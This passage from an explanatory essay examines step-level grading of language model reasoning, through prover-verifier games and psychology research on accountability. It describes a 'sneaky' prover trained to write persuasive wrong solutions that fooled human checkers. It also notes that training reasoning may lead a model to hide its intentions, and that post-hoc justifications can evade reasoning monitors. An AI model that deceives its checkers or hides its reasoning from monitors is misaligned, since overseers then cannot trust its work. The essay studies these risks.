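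After a model was trained only to get the right answer, contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly than the original model's. Skipped steps don't seem to have been the main problem. The solutions grew longer because the model solved each question in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible, though the answers stayed correct.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained a model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then learned to write solutions the verifier would score highly, in a helpful role that was meant to give correct solutions and a sneaky role that was meant to give wrong ones. The verifier scored whole solutions rather than individual steps, but this put similar pressure on the prover to write what a weaker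 reader could follow.

If $V'$ is the verifier's score minus the average for that batch of solutions, the helpful prover's reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if the answer is right and } V' > 0 \\ -V' & \text{if the answer is wrong and } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct solution that the verifier scores as less convincing than average gets −1, while a wrong solution with $V' = 0.5$ gets only −0.5. So if the verifier can't follow a skipped step, this reward could punish a correct solution more than a fairly convincing wrong one. The researchers chose to put persuasiveness before correctness because training went worse with a reward that did the reverse.

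By the end, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's. The prover also solved considerably more problems than the original model, but fewer than the model trained only on correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier was pretrained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but also hard to check. The researchers say poor settings may be the cause, but they also suspect that training can't work with a very weak verifier. If so, demanding simpler steps to suit weaker readers works only up to a point.

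Legible writing can also make errors more persuasive. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds, and contractors caught fewer of them. This result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, but it fits how the sneaky prover was rewarded. A fully written-out solution is easier to check, but its tidiness is not evidence that it is right.

### Expanding a step on request

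Training can produce checkable text without favouring long reasoning from the start. Kirchner and colleagues think their training may have reduced accuracy because the prover had to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. They suggest letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to rewrite the result for the reader. They also say that training the reasoning itself might encourage a model to hide its intentions.

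Kim and Lee (2026) developed this proposal in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They leave the solver unchanged and train a "translator" to rewrite the solver's solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. They design the training as a game whose equilibria correspond to translators that are both faithful and checkable. As long as the translator keeps the answer, making the solution legible can't reduce accuracy.

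The same approach could work for single steps. A grader that couldn't follow a step would ask the writer to justify it before giving a score, instead of guessing whether it was a leap or a gap. One sentence about odd numbers would be enough to justify line 2 of the first √2 proof, but justifying line 2 of the second would take the rest of the proof.

This would also keep most solutions short. If each of ten steps takes one line in brief and three in full, writing everything out takes 30 lines. If a grader can't follow two of the steps, the brief solution plus full versions of those two takes 16. A weaker grader would request full versions more often, but a stronger one wouldn't have to read unnecessary explanations.

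If a separate model such as CoT-Bridge expands the skipped steps, it might fill a gap that the writer could not, much as a completer can repair a wrong step. That is fine if the goal is a valid proof. But if the score is meant to train the policy, the policy would get credit for an argument it didn't have, so the policy should expand the steps itself.

Even then, a later justification may not reflect how the policy found the answer. A policy that recalled the answer to the dice problem could still write a good derivation when asked. This doesn't matter for a grader that judges whether the solution is valid, but it does for someone who monitors the reasoning for signs of misconduct, because a later expansion can't replace the original text.

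In the deletion experiment in *Mind the Gap*, models learned less from solutions with missing steps, which is a separate reason to want steps written out. But developers can deal with that by filling in the training solutions, without a grader that gives lower scores to sound reasoning that skips steps.

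## What people do when they must justify their reasoning

Students, doctors and civil servants also have to show their reasoning to people who will judge it. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself *accountability*. They study it by giving the same task to people who expect to explain themselves and to people who don't, then comparing how the two groups think.

### Conforming, qualifying and defending

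Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, made three predictions about people who must justify their views to others. If they know what their audience thinks, they will shift their views towards the audience's. If they don't know, they will look at the issue from several sides to prepare for objections. If they have already taken a position, they will put most of their effort into defending it.

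The researchers asked 325 people about capital punishment, affirmative action quotas, university tuition and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They promised one group anonymity. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about this partner, while others learned that the partner was consistently liberal or conservative. In each group, some people wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions and the rest did so afterwards.

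Coders then rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. A flat condemnation of the death penalty scored 1. Someone who saw two sides without relating them scored 3, and someone who explained when each side had a point scored 5. Opinion scores in the table also run from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more liberal opinions.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
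|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who listed their thoughts before giving an opinion, opinions moved about 0.7 points towards the views of a liberal audience and 0.4 points towards those of a conservative one. With an unknown audience, the average opinion hardly changed, but the thoughts became half a point more complex. Among people who gave their opinion first, the accountable ones had less complex thoughts than the anonymous ones, as the third prediction implies.

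Conformity seems to have required some thought, since people who gave their opinions first did not shift significantly. Tetlock and colleagues had expected it to be quick and almost automatic. They suggest that people imagined their partner's view of the issue and adopted part of it. Such changes don't always last. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards the audience's view and snap back when the audience is gone.

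The three responses resemble the conventional, hedged and wordy styles, but only by analogy. The closest match is between conformity and the conventional style, because a conventional method is a safe choice when a writer knows the reader prefers it.

Complex thinking overlaps only partly with hedging. Under this coding system, a qualifier or an admission of uncertainty could raise a score from 1 to 2. Higher scores required people to distinguish considerations and relate them to each other. Someone who supports the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes, and only when guilt is certain, has made a more exact claim without being less committed to it.

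The match between defending a position and being wordy is the weakest. Tetlock and colleagues describe people who had committed themselves as looking for as many reasons as they could to show that they were right. But accountable people listed slightly fewer thoughts than anonymous ones, averaging 2.7 to 2.9 liberal and conservative thoughts per issue compared with 3.0, not counting neutral thoughts. Accountability also made their reasoning simpler.

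### Irrelevant details and safe choices

Looking at an issue from several sides can also make judgment worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 students to predict the grades of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also learned that he was cheerful, played tennis a few times a month or had never dated anyone for more than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of people had rated each of these facts useless for predicting grades.

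The table shows how far the predictions were from the average grade of 3.0. A larger number means a bolder prediction.

| Information about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.575 | 0.62 |
| Hours and irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 |
| Hours and contradictory evidence | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| Hours and supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The irrelevant facts moved the predictions of unaccountable students 45% of the way back to the average, and those of accountable students 82% of the way. Psychologists call this pull toward the average the dilution effect. In a second task, participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, and the figures were similar, at 38% and 82%.

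Accountable students seem to have tried too hard to find a use for every detail. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades, while another thought his tennis showed energy and would improve his grades.

The first and last rows of the table are good evidence against the simpler explanation that accountable people play safe and stay near the middle of any scale. Accountable students were no more moderate when they knew only the hours of study, and they made bolder predictions when further evidence pointed the same way. They were, however, less confident in their predictions overall (4.39 against 4.71).

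An irrelevant but true remark can't invalidate a valid proof. It can do more harm in a forecast or a diagnosis, where the writer has to weigh every consideration and may let the irrelevant one affect the conclusion. A grader that rewards covering many considerations could therefore do more damage on such tasks than in mathematics.

People also choose differently when they have to justify a choice. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found that they leaned more towards options they could easily justify, such as a compromise between two extremes. In a later experiment, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) found that accountability strengthened people's preference for the status quo when a change would harm someone. Both results suggest that people favour what they can defend, though a compromise is not necessarily conventional and the status quo is not always wrong.

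What people can defend also depends on whom they answer to. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, with real account managers, researchers and creative staff from several agencies. It reports that accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the group they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information. An approach that is conventional for a researcher may be unusual for a copywriter, so accountability can favour different methods in different groups.

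### When accountability improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the evidence on when accountability reduces biases, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. Tetlock and Boettger note that people often become more self-critical if they learn they are accountable before they see the evidence, and if they don't know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience wants accuracy. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, cite Lerner and Tetlock's review for the conclusion that people accountable for accuracy pay closer attention to information and update their beliefs better.

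Several of Tetlock's experiments from the 1980s support this. In a legal decision task, people who had to justify their decisions remembered more of the evidence, and their first impressions no longer dominated their judgment. In another experiment, such people predicted more accurately how others had answered a personality test, and their confidence was more realistic. Considering more information helped people in these experiments, but it caused the dilution effect in the task about Robert.

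Accountability seems to do the most harm when people have something to defend. According to Tetlock and colleagues, Fox and Staw (1979) found that decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. A review published by the National Academies also lists cases in which accountable people were more easily persuaded by plausible but unsound reasoning.

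The effect of accountability also depends on the task. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a thesis that Tetlock supervised, found that holding people accountable generally did not improve their performance on politically charged tasks or tasks with a lot of randomness, and sometimes made it worse. Some types of accountability helped in some contexts.

### Judging the process or the outcome

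*Process accountability* means expecting to justify how one reached a decision. *Outcome accountability* means expecting to be judged on how the decision turned out. Scoring each step is closer to process accountability, and checking only the final answer is closer to outcome accountability.

Many psychologists have recommended process accountability, partly because people who answer for results can become anxious and cling to failing decisions. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), who had people judge the attitudes of others, compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure but no guidance. Their work is some of the evidence that accountability can make people's probability estimates more realistic. But they also found that people accountable for their process used irrelevant information more often.

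De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that the benefit depends on the structure of the task. In each of three studies, people predicted an outcome from several cues. In an elemental task, each cue adds a fixed amount to the outcome. In a configural task, the effect of one cue depends on another. With two cues, simple examples would be

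$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 \qquad\qquad y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_1x_2$$

Suppose $y$ is the yield of a field, $x_1$ the amount of fertiliser and $x_2$ the amount of rain. If fertiliser adds the same amount to the yield however much it rains, the first formula applies and people can work out a rule for each cue. If fertiliser works only when it rains, separate rules fail, and people may do better by remembering similar fields.

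Process accountability consistently led to better judgments than outcome accountability in the elemental tasks, but not in the configural ones. De Langhe and colleagues explain that process accountability improved people's use of rules but did not change their use of remembered examples. The benefit also varied with people's analytical intelligence and thinking style. This is evidence that justification helps explicit reasoning more than intuition, but not that it harms intuition.

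Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen found an even smaller effect in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. They asked people to justify their judgments in randomly chosen trials. This lowered people's confidence in those trials but did not change their accuracy or strategies. Tetlock and Boettger also found lower confidence, so accountability may sometimes make people sound less sure without changing how well they reason.

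### Following a rule that sometimes fails

Whether people are accountable for their process or their outcomes can also affect which mistakes they make. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) used a task in which people learn to predict uncertain outcomes from several cues. Process accountability encouraged people to follow the rules too closely, while outcome accountability encouraged them to stray too far. In two further studies, norms focused on the self weakened the first effect, and norms focused on others weakened the second.

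Whether conformity is a mistake depends on how good the rule is. Suppose a rule gives the right answer in a share $s$ of cases. A person who sometimes departs from it catches and corrects a share $d$ of its failures, but also abandons it, and gets the answer wrong, in a share $f$ of the cases where it would have worked. The person's accuracy is then

$$s(1-f) + (1-s)d$$

This is higher than $s$ only if $(1-s)d > sf$. With $d = 0.5$ and $f = 0.1$, departing from a rule that works 80% of the time raises accuracy to 82%, but departing from one that works 95% of the time lowers it to 88%. A bias towards standard methods would therefore do less harm in school maths, where those methods nearly always work, than on problems where they often fail. Patil and colleagues also conclude that the benefits of process accountability depend on how effective the prescribed rules are and how much of the outcome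 is unpredictable.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most of this research took place in single laboratory sessions, which gave people little time to learn from their results. Chang and colleagues therefore ran a ten-month tournament of geopolitical forecasts, in which they randomly assigned 1,850 people to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. The participants all received the same training in good forecasting practice, then worked alone or in teams. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

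The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score. If a forecaster gives option $k$ a probability $p_k$, and $o_k$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if not, the score is

$$\sum_k (p_k - o_k)^2$$

Zero is perfect. A forecast of 75% for an event that happens scores $0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.125$.

Forecasters under outcome accountability received these scores as questions closed. Those under process accountability received a monthly score for how they worked. Half of that score depended on the number of forecasts they made per question, the links in their justifications, their clicks on news stories and the number of longer comments they wrote. The researchers chose these behaviours because they had correlated with higher accuracy in the three previous years. For the other half, an average of about 11 trained raters judged how useful each justification was and how well it applied the training. The hybrid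 group was accountable for process and accuracy, weighted equally.

The table shows the average Brier score of each group's combined forecasts. The last column converts each score to the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the right answer on every two-option question to get the same score.

| Accountability | Brier score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
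| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |

Outcome accountability gave the best forecasts, but they were only slightly better than those under process accountability (Cohen's d = 0.23, about a quarter of a standard deviation). Individual forecasters in these two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. Chang and colleagues think that process accountability kept people close to standard practices, while outcome accountability encouraged them to learn what worked by trial and error.

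Differences in feedback and dropout could also account for part of the gap. The outcome group got accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group got its scores monthly and saw its Brier scores only after the season. More people left the process group. Among those working alone, 78% stayed, compared with 86% in the outcome group.

A separate comparison suggests that accountability itself improved forecasts. Forecasters accountable for outcomes scored 0.282, against 0.411 for people who were not accountable at all (lower is better; d = 0.49). But Chang and colleagues say the two groups were not well matched, and the unaccountable people received no feedback to learn from.

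The process score is the part of the experiment closest to a trained grader because, like a PRM, it relied on signs that had accompanied good results in the past. Forecasters who reported using the recommended practices were more accurate during this tournament, whichever group they were in. Yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate of the three. Rewarding people for including links doesn't necessarily make them more careful, although links in a justification may be a sign of care. Forecasters probably didn't just learn to inflate their process scores, since they didn't know exactly which behaviours counted.

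Process accountability did help the people who read the justifications. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing a justification from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of these changes improved accuracy, and the average improvement was similar whichever group had written the justification. This is a benefit in an organisation where people need to learn from each other, even if the writer's own forecasts are worse.

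Individual forecasters in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group, and their justifications were nearly as persuasive as the process group's. Cheng and colleagues' best model was also a hybrid, combining step scores with some checked answers.

### Thinking aloud

Putting thoughts into words might interfere with some kinds of reasoning even when nobody judges the words. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) found that thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems, which require a new way of looking at the problem, but not at problems they could solve step by step. Our tournament problem is a little like an insight problem, since the short solution depends on switching from counting matches to counting losers.

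Later research makes a general effect doubtful and is a good reason not to treat the 1993 result as proof that writing out reasoning suppresses insight. In *Verbalization and problem solving* (2010), Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty found that thinking aloud interfered more with spatial problems than with verbal ones, but no more with insight problems than with others. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined the results of 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, while asking people to explain or describe their thoughts improved it on average.

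These studies are also about putting thoughts into words, which is different from being judged on them. Sluga notes in *Hour of Judgment* that there is little research on how accountability affects creative problem solving.

The comparison with language models is also weak here because a person who stops talking can keep thinking silently. A policy that writes less may lose part of its reasoning, since each new line depends on the lines already written. A grader that led a policy to write more could therefore help it find an unusual solution, however the grader affected its choice of method.

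### What carries over to models

In Tetlock's experiments, people changed how they thought before anyone had judged them, because they expected a conversation and cared how they would come across in it. Accountable participants reported feeling more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), but also having more fun. Step grading can produce similar behaviour without any anticipation or concern for reputation.

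Best-of-N selection shows this most clearly, because it doesn't change the policy. Suppose a policy solves a problem by the standard method in 30% of its attempts, and the grader always scores that method highest. With four attempts, the chance that at least one uses the standard method is $1 - 0.7^4$, or about 76%, so the selected solutions will be much more conventional than the policy's usual ones. The human equivalent is an editor choosing among finished articles, rather than a writer changing an article to please the editor.

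Reinforcement learning is closer to accountability because it does change the model that writes the reasoning. If a grader consistently gives higher scores to the standard method, training makes that method more common, much as people moved towards their audience's views when they knew them. Of the findings about people, this one is the most likely to carry over, since it requires only a stable preference and some way for the writer to adapt to it. The model can adapt without information about the preference in advance, because it is trained on scores that reflect it.

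The effect of an unknown audience is much less likely to carry over to a policy. People with such an audience try to answer objections that may never come, while a policy is trained on the scores it receives. Suppose developers pick a grader at random for each solution. If half of the graders add 0.1 for a hedge and the other half deduct 0.1, the average effect is zero, and training wouldn't consistently push the policy towards more hedges or fewer. If 60% add 0.1 and 40% deduct it, a hedge gains 0.02 on average, so training would favour hedging. Keeping people uncertain about their audience may make them more self-critical, but varying the graders won't do the same for a policy unless self-critical solutions earn higher scores.

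Defending a position seems to depend even more on motives. A person may stick to a mistake to avoid embarrassment, while a policy can learn not to admit mistakes because the scoring rule, such as taking the lowest step score, gives no credit for correcting them. Developers can change the rule, but that wouldn't reassure a person who is afraid of looking foolish.

The dilution effect falls somewhere in between. People found meaning in irrelevant facts because they wanted a judgment they could defend. A grader could encourage similar text by awarding points for every consideration a solution mentions, but the extra considerations may or may not also distort the policy's conclusions. The forecasting result may carry over for a simpler reason. Signs of careful work can become unreliable once people or policies gain something by producing them, with or without a concern for reputation.

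Language models also learn from a lot of human writing, so they might imitate people who must justify their reasoning when a prompt describes an audience. A researcher could adapt the design by Tetlock and colleagues to test this without training a model. One prompt would mention no reader, another would mention a reader with unknown preferences, and a third would mention a reader who prefers standard methods. Some models would state their answer first and others would reason first. If the wording or choice of method changed between prompts, the description of the audience would be enough to explain the change, since no grader would have scored anything.

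The changes may also last for different lengths of time. A person who only went along with an audience can return to their old opinion when the audience leaves. The effect of best-of-N selection ends when the selection stops. But a policy trained on a grader's scores can keep writing in the favoured style after developers remove the grader.
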